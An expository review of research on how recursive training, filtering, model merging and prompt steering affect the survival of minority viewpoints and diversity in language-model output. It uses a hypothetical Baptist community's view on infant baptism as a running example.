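In tests where the holders had very unequal mixtures of pictures, filtering was often worse than choosing at random. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, random selection had a recall (a measure of how much of the real images' variety is covered) of 0.48, while three existing filters scored between 0.35 and 0.47. When every holder had a representative mixture, filters slowed the decline in image quality. They also helped with photographs of faces even when the holders' references were unequal, probably because all faces share a basic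 structure.

Combining references from several data holders, without sharing their original images, reduced the damage. In the first method, each holder helps compute a stand-in for its own data and uses it to score every generated image. The program then selects images that suit many holders, giving less credit for each additional image that suits the same holder. In the second, a server sends out an estimate of the average collection, each holder moves it toward its own data, and the server averages the results and repeats. Recall on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.58 with the first method and 0.57 with the second.

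If the results carry over to text, a community that curates its own data could preserve its majority view but lose its internal disagreements. Its archive may contain few dissenting posts, and a filter can easily misclassify unusual arguments as bad ones. The community could instead collect references from several congregations or factions and require the selected posts to represent each of them. An average of the whole archive would be less useful because the majority would dominate it.

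Joining a larger pool also carries a risk, since the paper warns that a majority of biased participants could impose a collective bias through the shared reference. The averaging method typically gives each holder equal weight, so one Baptist archive among ten would count for 10% even if it supplied only 1% of the text. If the pool weighted holders by size, the archive would have little influence, and the filter might discard both the community's majority view and its dissenting views.

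### Rewarding variety across roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), a training method that tries to use prompts to preserve variety. During training, the model answers each question six times, with a different instruction each time, such as "You are role 1" or "You are role 2". The numbers have no prior meaning, and the model learns by trial and error what to do with them.

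A separate model scores the quality of each answer. Answers that reach the quality threshold for that question also earn a diversity reward based on their distance from the most similar of the other five answers. Using the nearest neighbour prevents five identical answers from being rewarded because the sixth is unusual. Training also penalises excessive length, changes of language and formatting tricks. When the prompt has no role number, the model is meant to answer normally.

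The researchers trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on 10,000 prompts. With the model's reasoning step turned off, the semantic variety of its answers to held-out open-ended questions rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Its 100 answers to a request for a shade of blue included 40 different shades, more than twice as many as before. Its average accuracy on seven general tests also rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, although almost all of this gain came from three of them.

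Training mattered more than the role numbers alone. With the same role instructions, the trained model had 77% more semantic variety than the original model. Rewarding only diversity made answers more varied, but accuracy under the role prompts collapsed. Rewarding only quality reduced variety. Written personas, such as a creative problem solver, gave smaller gains than the numbered roles.

The gains were uneven. Variety rose only from 0.155 to 0.176 when the task was to propose a future scientific paper from earlier work. With reasoning turned on, variety on a test of novel answers tripled, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. In one published example, the models were asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model named a different book in each of its six roles, but some of them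 seem doubtful answers.

A more basic limitation for viewpoints is that the reward compares one answer from each role, so a role could give the same answer every time and still earn full credit. In terms of the entropy formula, the method rewards differences between contexts but may do nothing for dissent within one. The roles also don't correspond to real communities, and the reward doesn't depend on whether their shares match those of real opinions.

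None of the experiments trained a later model on the output. If people published answers from all six roles equally often, the next corpus might be more varied than one written with ordinary prompts. But the method adds no outside data, and the paper acknowledges that the original model's abilities limit how varied the answers can be. A view that has disappeared from that model would have to come from another source.

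## Whether a loss in one context spreads to others

Most of the calculations so far assume that each community has its own model. In practice, one network serves every community, and training it on one community's text can change what it writes for another. So being the majority view in one context protects a view only to the extent that the network keeps contexts separate.

### Separate islands

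The standard idealized case of this in population genetics is Sewall Wright's island model. A species lives on many islands, and each population breeds mostly within itself. Drift removes variety on every island, but different islands settle on different gene variants, so the species as a whole keeps them. Migrants bring back variants that an island has lost and make the islands more alike.

Geneticists describe the outcome with the fixation index, F_ST. Write H_T for the chance that two documents drawn from the whole corpus express different views, and H_S for the same chance when both come from one community. Then

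F_ST = (H_T − H_S) / H_T

The index is 0 if every community has the same mix of views, and 1 if each community is unanimous but they don't all agree. Like mutual information, it measures how much of the variety lies between communities. If m of a community's documents in each generation come from the corpus at large, the index settles near

F_ST ≈ 1 / (2m + 1)

This matches the shortfall in diversity in Gilestro's formula for fresh real samples.

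If 100 communities each write 100 documents per generation, and each split 70/30 on some question, two random documents from the whole corpus disagree 42% of the time.

| Outside documents per community per generation | F_ST | Chance that two documents from one community disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 (one every ten generations) | 0.83 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 40% |

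If no documents move between communities, each community settles on one view, and the corpus as a whole keeps both permanently. With one outside document per generation, the communities drift together, so the whole corpus can eventually lose one of the views, although with 10,000 documents this would take roughly 18,000 generations on average.

Documents that migrate in from the whole corpus threaten a community's majority view much more when that view is rare elsewhere. Suppose 70% of Baptist posts express v, compared with 0.8% of the whole corpus. If one of the community's 100 documents in each generation comes from the whole corpus, the expected share of v in the community falls to 35% after 69 generations. If ten do, it falls to 25% after ten generations. Fresh posts by Baptists would instead keep v common on the board.

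The islands also have to lose different things. Gilestro gives a formula for the chance that at least one of N models still holds a rare item, when each model holds it with probability q and the correlation between them is ρ:

P(at least one holds it) = ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)^N)

If each of ten models has a 30% chance of keeping a dissenting view and the losses are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one model keeps it. With a correlation of 0.5 the chance falls to 64%, and with a correlation of 1 it is 30%, the same as for a single model. Losses could be correlated in this way across contexts that share a network's parameters, even if no document moves from one community to another.

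### Three websites in one model

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran the largest set of experiments relevant to how strongly contexts affect each other inside one language model. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on 8,000 human texts, had it write new ones, and put these in a pool with more human texts. In every later generation, they fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on 4,000 texts from the pool, then added its output and more human texts to the pool. They picked each fresh model at random from four kinds with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and ran each chain of models for 20 generations.

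The damage depended heavily on the source dataset. On a set of general tweets, chains hardly changed when generated text made up a sixteenth of each addition, and the losses stopped growing once it made up half. Losses were much smaller on some other datasets. To find out why, Kovač and colleagues divided four datasets into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each cluster. The most consistent pattern was that clusters with a varied vocabulary lost more quality and diversity. Clusters of high-quality text tended to lose less.

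They then trained one model on three sources. Each of 200 mixed clusters combined a cluster of Wikipedia paragraphs, one of Reddit posts and one of tweets. In every generation the model wrote equal numbers of paragraphs, posts and tweets, with a separate instruction for each type. If a shared network merges its contexts, the properties of the tweets should help predict what happens to the Wikipedia paragraphs. If it keeps them separate, only the properties of the original Wikipedia paragraphs should help predict this.

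The researchers measured six properties of the human text in each domain, such as its quality, length and variety of meaning, which gave 18 predictors. They related these to six outcomes, the loss of quality and the loss of semantic diversity in each of the three domains. Of the resulting 108 coefficients, 21 were statistically significant, and only three of those linked different domains. Assuming the usual 5% threshold, which the paper applies to its single-domain regressions, chance alone would produce the numbers in the last column:

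| | Coefficients tested | Significant | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a domain | 36 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Between domains | 72 | 3 | 3.6 |

Significant links between domains are therefore about as common as false positives would be, while half of the links within domains are significant. The tests share the same 200 chains, so they aren't fully independent. Kovač and colleagues call the shifts "highly modular" and suggest that different parts of the internet may change separately, even when models train on a mixture of them.

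This is the best evidence that context can protect a community's text inside a shared network, but it is weaker than it looks. The regression compares chains with each other, so it detects an effect only if the effect varies with one of the six properties. If training on Reddit posts damaged the Wikipedia paragraphs by the same amount in all 200 chains, no coefficient would show it. A comparison with chains trained only on the same Wikipedia clusters would reveal that damage. The regression could also miss weak associations, because with 200 chains and 18 predictors it has only about a 50% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.15.

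The set-up also made it easier for the model to keep the domains separate. All three received equal shares of the generated text, so none was rare. A community with a 1% share would have about 40 texts in a training sample of 4,000, and with so few examples the model might well rely more on what it learned from other text. The separate instructions also always told the model which domain it was writing for. Finally, tweets and encyclopaedia paragraphs differ in almost every respect. Two Christian discussion boards that disagree about infant baptism share most of their vocabulary and style, which presumably makes them harder for a model to keep apart.

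Finally, the outcomes were quality and diversity, which don't show whether a community's majority view has changed.

### Partisan tweets that turned neutral

One experiment in the same paper does track political positions. Kovač and colleagues used about 95,000 tweets from 2021 by US senators. A larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). The researchers split the tweets into left-wing and right-wing groups and built five datasets, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tweets from the left-wing group. They ran chains on each dataset and had Llama 3.3 70B score the output.

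Over the generations, the tweets remained about politics, but strongly partisan ones on both sides became rarer and neutral ones more common. The shares of moderately partisan tweets stayed about the same. The average position moved furthest in the most one-sided datasets, where it shifted toward the centre. A moderately left-wing dataset moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one crossed over to the left. When the researchers excluded neutral tweets, the leftward pull was stronger. They suggest two tendencies, one toward neutral text and one toward the left.

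In the two datasets where every human tweet came from the same side, the output still moved toward the centre, so the position that weakened was, at least broadly, the local majority's. This doesn't mean the most common position lost its lead. Senators also post holiday greetings and announcements about local funding, so strongly partisan tweets may have been a minority even in a one-sided dataset. If so, their decline was an ordinary loss of the tail within a context.

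The pull most likely comes from the pretrained model's existing tendencies, or prior, since every generation started from a fresh pretrained model and chains with very different data moved toward the same region. When Kovač and colleagues used only one kind of model per chain, Falcon's output ended up slightly further left than the others' and Llama's slightly less far left. But the models also sampled with a cutoff that discards any token less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one, which could have removed unusual wording at every step. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, and it used only models of this size. The pull also isn't always to the left, since repeated fine-tuning moved GPT-2's output to the right in an experiment by Wang and colleagues.

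A model's prior affects a community much as an inflow of outside documents does. If a model's output reflected its training data with 90% weight and its prior with 10%, and the prior expressed v 0.8% of the time, the share of v on the Baptist board would fall from 70% to 25% in ten generations. Ten outside documents in every hundred would cause the same drop. If half of each training set consisted of fresh Baptist posts, the share would settle at about 57%, so new local text can preserve a local majority despite the prior, though a smaller one than before.

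Human text that conflicts with a model's prior may also have less influence during training. On Wikipedia, Kovač and colleagues saw the largest drops in quality and diversity at intermediate proportions of generated text, not at the highest. They suspect that models learn more readily from text that matches their prior, as generated text does, and so learn less from human text when both are available. To check that this could explain the diversity pattern, they simulated a simple model that draws whole numbers with a built-in bias toward even ones. The same pattern appeared only when the "human" data contained no even numbers. An opinion that a pretrained model rarely expresses might have the same disadvantage.

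In Le's experiment with Darwin and Melville, restarting each generation from pretrained weights seemed to bring back rare words. The same practice could weaken a rare opinion, because a pretrained model can produce the words Baptists use but doesn't necessarily present their view of baptism as the usual one.

### When narrowing on one question narrows another

Reinforcement learning provides the clearest evidence that a loss of variety can spread. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics questions and rewarded only correct final answers. In each round the model answered a question several times, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for that question.

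If every answer to a question is wrong, none scores above the average, so the reward does not directly change the model's behaviour on that question. If training on solved questions did not affect unsolved ones, the model would therefore give as wide a range of wrong answers to the unsolved questions as it did before training. Song and colleagues found fewer different answers than the original model produced in the same number of attempts. Since no reward acted directly on the unsolved questions, they conclude that the narrowing came from the solved ones, and call this a "transfer of diversity degradation". Training also included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but any effect of that penalty should have been to preserve variety.

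The comparison averages over the questions that each model had not yet solved, and these sets probably differed, since the trained model solved questions faster at first but fewer in the end. If the trained model's unsolved set included more of the easier questions, which tend to get fewer different answers, that could explain part of the gap.

The mechanism is still plausible, because training that rewards one answer per question can teach a network to commit to a line of reasoning early, and nothing confines that habit to the rewarded questions. This would also explain why Kovač and colleagues found so little spread, since their models learned to imitate varied text in three very different formats. Song and colleagues' models instead learned to concentrate on one answer, and their questions were all of the same kind. If so, a loss spreads more easily between similar contexts and when training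 rewards concentration, although no experiment has varied these two conditions separately.

For viewpoints, the closest parallel is preference training. Annotators mostly judge replies to ordinary questions, and the model's replies to those questions become more uniform. If the narrowing transfers, replies to a prompt from a Baptist board could also become more uniform, even if no annotator saw such a prompt. Dissenting views on baptism would then appear less often because of unrelated judgements. This inference rests on results in mathematics, where one answer is correct and the others are errors. A model might narrow its guesses at a number without narrowing its range of opinions. Those results also concern the variety of answers to each question, so they don't show that one community's majority view replaces another's.

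Song and colleagues reduced the loss by adding a bonus for answers that the model had rarely given to the same question. They could do this because their questions drew fewer than 50 different answers on average, and a program could tell when two were equivalent. Opinions are much harder to sort this way.

### Several models, one pool of text

Separate models might keep communities apart even if a single network doesn't. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its part and then generated continuations of real passages. They pooled and shuffled all the continuations, then divided them equally among the copies for the next round. They ran ten rounds with OPT-125m and with GPT-2, and measured average perplexity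 on real text.

A single model was best only up to three rounds for OPT-125m and two for GPT-2. Averaged over all ten rounds, four copies did best with both models. Groups of 16 started badly, because each copy had only a sixteenth of the text, but they improved while the single model got worse. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, 16 copies were best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text reduced the differences between the groups but hardly changed which number of copies was best after a given number of rounds.

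In island terms, this is a test of complete mixing. Every copy drew on the same shuffled pool after each round, and the pool was divided at random, so no copy had a community of its own in which a local majority view could persist. Hodel and West's explanation is that different models make different errors and can learn from each other's output, whereas a single model trains only on its own. Adding models isn't enough by itself. When two identical copies trained on the same full dataset, the collapse continued, and Kovač and colleagues likewise found that using up to 20 models per generation didn't change their main results on quality and diversity.

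In a smaller comparison that comes closer to real communities, Hodel and West trained one model on Wikipedia text and another on the Penn Treebank, which is largely newspaper articles, and tested each on its own kind of text. In every round, the two models together had lower perplexity than a single model trained and tested on both collections. But they already had lower perplexity after training on the original human text, before any model had trained on generated text, so at least part of the advantage came from specialisation. The two collections were also equally long, whereas a community with 1% of a corpus would have to train its own model on that 1%. The bad start of the groups of 16 shows that models trained on small shares of the text can perform poorly.

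Separate models can still converge if they read each other's output. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analyse a network of models that each have their own real data and also train on generated text from the others. For every part of real data, a model uses λ parts of generated text. If the exchange is symmetric and the models learn their training data perfectly, then in the long run

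D_out ≤ D_data / (1 + λμ₂)²

D_data is the average difference between the models' real datasets, and D_out is the average difference between their outputs. μ₂ measures how well connected the network is, and it is 0 if the network contains groups that exchange nothing with each other.

If two models use equal amounts of real and generated text, λ is 1. If each takes half of its generated text from the other, μ₂ is 1 and a quarter of the original difference remains. If each takes 1%, μ₂ is 0.02 and 96% remains. By the same method, a Baptist model that trains half on fresh Baptist posts and half on generated text would continue to express v 70% of the time if it wrote all the generated text itself. The share would be about 47% if half of the generated text came from the general pool, and about 35% if all of it did.

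Wei and colleagues tested their theory on image generators, four of which had access to different classes of pictures. The generators' outputs became alike faster when they used more generated pictures and when the network had more connections. The isolated generators were an exception, but the researchers attribute the variety among them to model instability, not to meaningful differences. Isolation can keep models different while ruining each model's output. It can also reduce variety within a community through narrow filtering, as in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*.

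The models in a real ecosystem also don't contribute equally. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) keeps the population of models fixed and varies how much of a common pool one supplier writes. A dominant supplier slowed the drift more than it changed its direction. This result is for the pool as a whole, and a small community within it could still be affected differently.

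### Merging models that disagree

Developers can also mix models by averaging their parameters, without exchanging any text. Gilestro compares this with blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are an average of their parents. If a model learns from the averaged output of N parents, a very rare item is N times as likely to be present in the average, but appears there at 1/N of the frequency. These effects cancel, so the item is as likely to survive as it would be with one randomly chosen parent. Keeping each item at the highest frequency found in any parent gives rare items a better chance, but somebody has to check which parent is right.

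With trained language models, the practical alternative to averaging is routing, which sends each question to the specialist model trained for it. Gilestro tested both on difficult puzzles and arithmetic. With 7-billion-parameter models, the averaged model answered 41% of the questions correctly, the same as the best single specialist, while routing reached 50%. Averaging did no harm on easy tasks that the original 7-billion-parameter model could already handle. For a community, routing would mean recognising a Baptist prompt and sending it to a Baptist model, which works only if the prompt reveals the community.

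Repeated mixing did more damage. Gilestro trained three lines of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a new skill in each of six generations. Lines that had to merge with another line every generation ended with 27% accuracy, compared with 80% for lines that never merged and 66% for lines that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier. The lines learned skills, not opinions, from human-made datasets, and Gilestro tested how the choice of partners shapes a whole population only in simulation.

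Long separation didn't by itself make models incompatible. Specialists in unrelated skills merged successfully even after twelve times the usual amount of training. The damage in a single merge came from conflicting answers to the same prompt. In one test, Gilestro taught two specialists to sort lists when the request didn't mention a direction, one in ascending order and the other in descending order. On these requests the merged model was right 2%, 12% and 16% of the time in three runs, and either parent 23% to 25%. (Conflict doesn't explain everything, since in the six-generation experiment the collapse came at about the same time whether the lines learned their conflicting skills early or late.)

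A request to sort a list that doesn't specify ascending or descending order is a bare prompt, and so is a question about infant baptism that names no church. Any single answer a merged model gives to such a prompt contradicts one of its parent models. Training one model on both communities' text avoids that conflict if the text shows which community it comes from, because the model can then learn a different answer for each.

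## Whether a prompt can bring a minority view back

A model that no longer gives a view in answer to a bare prompt may still give it when the user adds the right context. Researchers use "steering" to mean adding a persona, examples or instructions to a prompt so that the model answers from a particular perspective.

Steering a model toward a minority view can succeed in three separate ways. The view can appear at all (presence). It can appear as often as it does among people in the prompted context (proportion). And the model can state it as its holders would, with their reasons and alongside their other opinions (fidelity).

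For example, a model that expresses v in every answer to a prompt from the Baptist community achieves presence but not proportion, because its answers omit the 30% who dissent. A model that expresses v in exactly 70% of its answers could still lack fidelity if it gave reasons that no Baptist would give.

The steering experiments test what a prompt can recover from a single model, so they don't show whether the same prompt would still work after several generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output.

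### Steering a model toward a group's answers

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced a widely used measure of steering. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, along with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the options with the shares of a group that chose them:

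alignment = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting along the answer scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

On a two-option question that splits a community 70/30, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 0.7, while one that flips a coin scores 0.8, even though its answers don't show which view most of the community holds. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean that a model represents the local majority view better.

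The steerability test used three kinds of prompt to name the group: an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biographical statement, and an instruction to pretend to be a member. The steerability score is the best of the three results on each question, averaged over all questions. This is generous, since a user can't know in advance which wording will work best.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested whether prompts could steer models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs toward the views of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models came somewhat closer to the groups' real answers. But the match usually improved by a similar factor for every group, so the groups that a model had matched badly before were still behind. None of the gaps between groups disappeared.

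One of the models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically gave a single option a probability above 99% even without a persona. For example, it gave a probability above 99% to approving of President Joe Biden. Its answers resembled the most common opinions of liberals and moderates much more than the range of opinions those groups hold. Santurkar and colleagues call this close to a caricature. These models are several generations old, but later studies found the same kind of narrowing.

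*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares two ways of steering a model. Persona steering asks the model to answer as a group, such as Democrats. Few-shot steering also gives the model the group's real answer shares on the five most similar questions. The paper obtains the model's answer shares in three ways: from percentages the model writes out, from a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and from the probabilities it gives to the options.

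The table shows the average distance from the real shares over both kinds of steering and three datasets. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 is a perfect match:

| Model | Written percentages | 30 simulated answers | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
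| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option an equal share would score 0.363, which is better than the option probabilities of all three models tested. Even the best score leaves a large error. On a two-option question, a distance of 0.23 would mean estimating a real share of 70% as 47% or 93%.

The models were better at describing a group's opinions than at producing them in the right proportions. Chance explains some of the difference, because even 30 draws from the real distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. But Meister and colleagues found a similar gap when they told a model the exact bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities the model assigned to heads and tails were far from the coin's bias, but the percentages it wrote and the sequences of flips it generated were much closer.

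The corpus used in recursive training mostly contains answers, not tables of percentages. If a model can report that 70% of a community holds v, but expresses v every time it writes as a member, that text will contain no dissent for the next model to learn from. A program could instead pick a position at random according to the reported percentages and prompt the model to argue for it. Meister and colleagues suggest that sampling from the reported percentages may be promising. This would help each view appear in the right proportion, but it would not make the model's account of a view more faithful to what its holders believe.

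They also found that steering worked less well for tastes than for political and cultural values. To measure tastes, they asked 346 people how likely they were to read various books, then tested whether models could predict the ratings of different groups. Steering may also work poorly for small communities whose views are not part of a well-known stereotype, since naming such a community would give the model little information about what its members think.

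### How a group's opinions fit together

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether steering preserves the connections between opinions. (By a marginal distribution they mean a group's answers to one question taken alone. In the terms used so far, those shares are conditional, because they belong to a particular group.)

One paper compared two ways of steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, toward the views of ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. One was a persona prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, which has a separate add-on for each group, trained on Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions. The steered model gave 500 answers to each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values.

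On single questions, OpinionGPT came closer to the real answers than the unsteered model for all ten groups, and persona prompts did so for nine. OpinionGPT improved more than persona prompts for eight groups. The unsteered model already gave less varied answers than people do. Persona prompts reduced the variety further, often producing the same stereotypical answer every time, while OpinionGPT often overstated the disagreement within a group.

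That is the clearest evidence here that naming a group in a prompt can reduce the variety of views a model expresses for that group. A Baptist persona would bring back v but leave out the community's dissenters. Williams and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found the same lack of variety within groups, and some that found that responses to persona prompts relied on stereotypes.

Even a model that matches the Baptist community's share on every question could combine opinions in ways that are rare among real Baptists. Suppose that 70% of the community holds v and 70% wants each congregation to govern itself. Anywhere from 40% to 70% of the community could hold both opinions, so a model could get each share right and still get the overlap wrong.

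Williams and colleagues looked for a related error at the level of groups. They calculated each group's average answer to the 175 questions with ordered options, then measured how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across the ten groups. For example, groups that consider family more important might also value respect for authority more. They compared the resulting pattern with the pattern in the human data, where a score of 1 means that the two patterns match perfectly. They then repeated the comparison after combining the questions into 12 topics:

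| | Pairs of questions | Pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Human answers with the connections shuffled | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the human data against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both methods reproduced very little of the real pattern. OpinionGPT did better than persona prompts on single questions but worse on the connections between questions. This may be because OpinionGPT trains each group's add-on separately, so the groups can diverge in ways that real groups don't, while persona prompts all use one model. If so, keeping communities in separate models could protect each community's answers and still distort how the communities relate to one another.

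The experiment used one small model, English prompts and only ten groups, some of which overlap. It also drew each answer independently, so no simulated person answered more than one question. Williams and colleagues suggest having each simulated respondent complete the whole survey with its earlier answers in the prompt, which would show whether the model combines opinions as real people do.

Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model gives the real reasons people hold a view. A direct test would mix a model's posts with posts by members of the community and ask other members which arguments they recognise as their own. The survey studies described here don't include such a test.

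### Examples in place of a label

A user can also steer a model by showing it texts from a community without naming the community. In principle, very few texts are needed. Suppose a model reproduces the invented corpus perfectly and is shown one post that expresses v. About 88% of such posts come from the Baptist community, so the chance that the next post from the same source also expresses v rises from 0.8% to 61%.

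Examples in the prompt can bring a view back even when its community has nearly disappeared. If the community's share of the corpus had fallen from 1% to 0.01%, one example would raise the chance of v only to about 5%, but two would raise it to 69%. If the share had fallen to zero, no number of examples would bring the community back in this calculation, although a real model might still imitate them.

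Real models, especially those trained as assistants, use such evidence less well. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls the relevant ability in-context steerability, which means using new information in the prompt to override the model's existing tendencies. The paper distinguishes this from the more familiar use of examples to bring out a skill the model already has, such as translation.

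To measure it, they collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many of the tasks consist of one person's answers or preferences. The model reads a description of the task and some of that person's answers, then predicts the next one. The researchers record how often its top choice is correct. They also record its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real answer.

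They compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Instruction tuning is part of post-training. In 76 comparisons of steerability, the instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 and more accurate in only 7. On tests of general skills, it was more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. Post-training therefore seems to weaken steerability specifically, rather than the general ability to use examples.

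Accuracy understates the damage. The next table shows how well three versions of Gemma 3 predicted individual people's answers to the World Values Survey. The middle column converts the loss into a typical probability (a geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms:

| Version of Gemma 3 | Loss | Typical probability of the real answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.50 | 22% | 42.1% |
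| Instruction-tuned | 4.10 | 1.7% | 40.4% |
| Spectrum-tuned | 1.36 | 26% | 42.6% |

The instruction-tuned version predicted a person's answer correctly almost as often as the pretrained one. But when it was wrong, it had often given the person's real answer almost no probability. A model like this might state a community's majority view correctly and still almost never produce the community's dissenting views.

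Spectrum Tuning further trains the pretrained model on many such tasks. Each training text contains a description followed by several examples in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. The first output has many possible values, so the model does best by spreading probability over all of them in realistic proportions. For later outputs, it learns to adjust those proportions to the examples it has already seen.

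On tasks from sources outside its training data, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the pretrained model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. For free text, it usually only matched the pretrained model. It also helped when the prompt contained a description but no examples. In 21 comparisons with target distributions, mostly of human opinions, its answer shares were closer to the target than the pretrained model's in 10 and further away in one. The instruction-tuned models were further from the target than the pretrained ones on every dataset.

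Much of the variety that the method restores was already in the pretrained model, and the method adds a better ability to follow descriptions. The pretrained models gave only about half of their probability to valid answers, compared with more than 90% after Spectrum Tuning. However, the Spectrum-tuned models are worse assistants. They scored below the instruction-tuned versions on general tests and often failed to follow requests such as a limit of five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best reply and covering a range of replies may be partly incompatible goals.

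They suggest that post-training may reduce steerability by creating tendencies too strong for examples to override, or by training models too much on tasks with one correct answer, but they don't establish the cause. Reward models, which score answers during preference training, could also contribute. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on survey questions and found that they tended to favour the same groups' opinions. Naming a target group in the prompt was not enough to overcome this. In the earlier calculation, preference training weakened v in its own community because the reward ignored the context.

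### More claims, mainly from English sources

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the effect of asking language models about a topic in many different ways. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, using 200 kinds of prompts, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics. Most of the topics were historical events or public figures from 12 countries.

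A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and the researchers grouped claims that imply each other. They calculated the effective number of different claims, which is the exponential of an entropy, like the Vendi score. They also adjusted the sample sizes so that a model with many rare claims was not at a disadvantage.

In most model families, newer models made more varied claims than older ones; Qwen was the exception. GPT-5 scored highest, with an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic, but the top 40 web pages from a simple Google search contained at least 3,110, or about 19% more. Models made more varied claims when given search results to work from. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, and Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more, which could narrow their answers. The measure also counts false claims, so more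 variety isn't always better.

To see whose knowledge the models reproduced, the study also compared their claims for eight countries with the English Wikipedia article on each topic and the article in the local language. In five of the countries, the answers covered significantly more of the English article than of the local one. In the other three, the difference was not significant.

The increase in variety is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are already narrowing year by year. But it doesn't show that recursive training is harmless, because these models are not successive generations trained on one another's output, and their developers changed much else between releases. The increase is also in total variety, and a model can make many more claims about a country while drawing nearly all the additional ones from English sources.

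Search results didn't solve this problem. They raised variety much more for topics from some countries than others, and the gain was larger where the search results themselves were more varied. The researchers searched from the United States. They discuss the result as being about questions asked in English, so it doesn't show how much a prompt in the local language would recover. For a community that writes in its own language, such a prompt could be the most natural way to steer the model.

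### Who supplies the prompt

In all of these tests, the researcher already knows which group to name, but most users don't name one. If a model still expresses a view only when the prompt mentions the community that holds it, the view will mainly reach people who already know the community exists.

The exposure of a view can be defined as its average share over the prompts that people really use. Write q(x) for the fraction of all prompts on the subject that have the form x. Then

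exposure(v) = Σ q(x) p(v | x), over all prompts x

This is the law of total probability again, with the mixture of real prompts replacing the mixture of communities in the corpus. A model's developers control p(v | x), and its users determine q(x).

Suppose 10,000 people each ask one question about infant baptism. 9,900 use a bare prompt, and 100 write a prompt that points to the Baptist community. If the model reproduces the original corpus perfectly, about 79 people in the first group and 70 in the second get an answer that expresses v. The exposure of v is then about 1.5%.

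Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 over several generations would change these numbers as follows, using the shares calculated earlier for a view that depends on a single token:

| | v under a bare prompt | v under a community prompt | People who meet v without naming the community | People who meet v after naming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.8% | 70% | 79 | 70 |
| After one generation | 0.24% | 74% | 24 | 74 |
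| After three generations | 0.008% | 84% | 1 | 84 |

After three generations, v appears more often than before when the prompt names its community, so the model would pass a test of whether v is still present. Total exposure to v falls by less than half, to about 0.85%. But the number of people who encounter v without looking for it falls from 79 to about one. If most of the 100 people who named the community are Baptists, hardly anyone outside the community will read v.

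Exposure also affects the next generation of models. If people publish answers at the same rate regardless of the prompt, the exposure of v equals its share of the newly generated text on this subject. Users who supply a community's context therefore help keep its view in the corpus, but some of that benefit disappears when they publish the answer without the prompt.

A model can often give a much wider range of answers on request than it gives by default. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, call the default range accessible diversity and the wider range latent diversity. They asked several leading models to write about well-known members of a profession, such as chemists, and to prove mathematical theorems. To measure latent diversity, they repeatedly asked for new answers, excluding all earlier ones.

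In ten ordinary answers, each model named on average only 1.9 to 4 different people. In the most extreme case, accessible diversity was about 1% of latent diversity. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published about 200 proofs.

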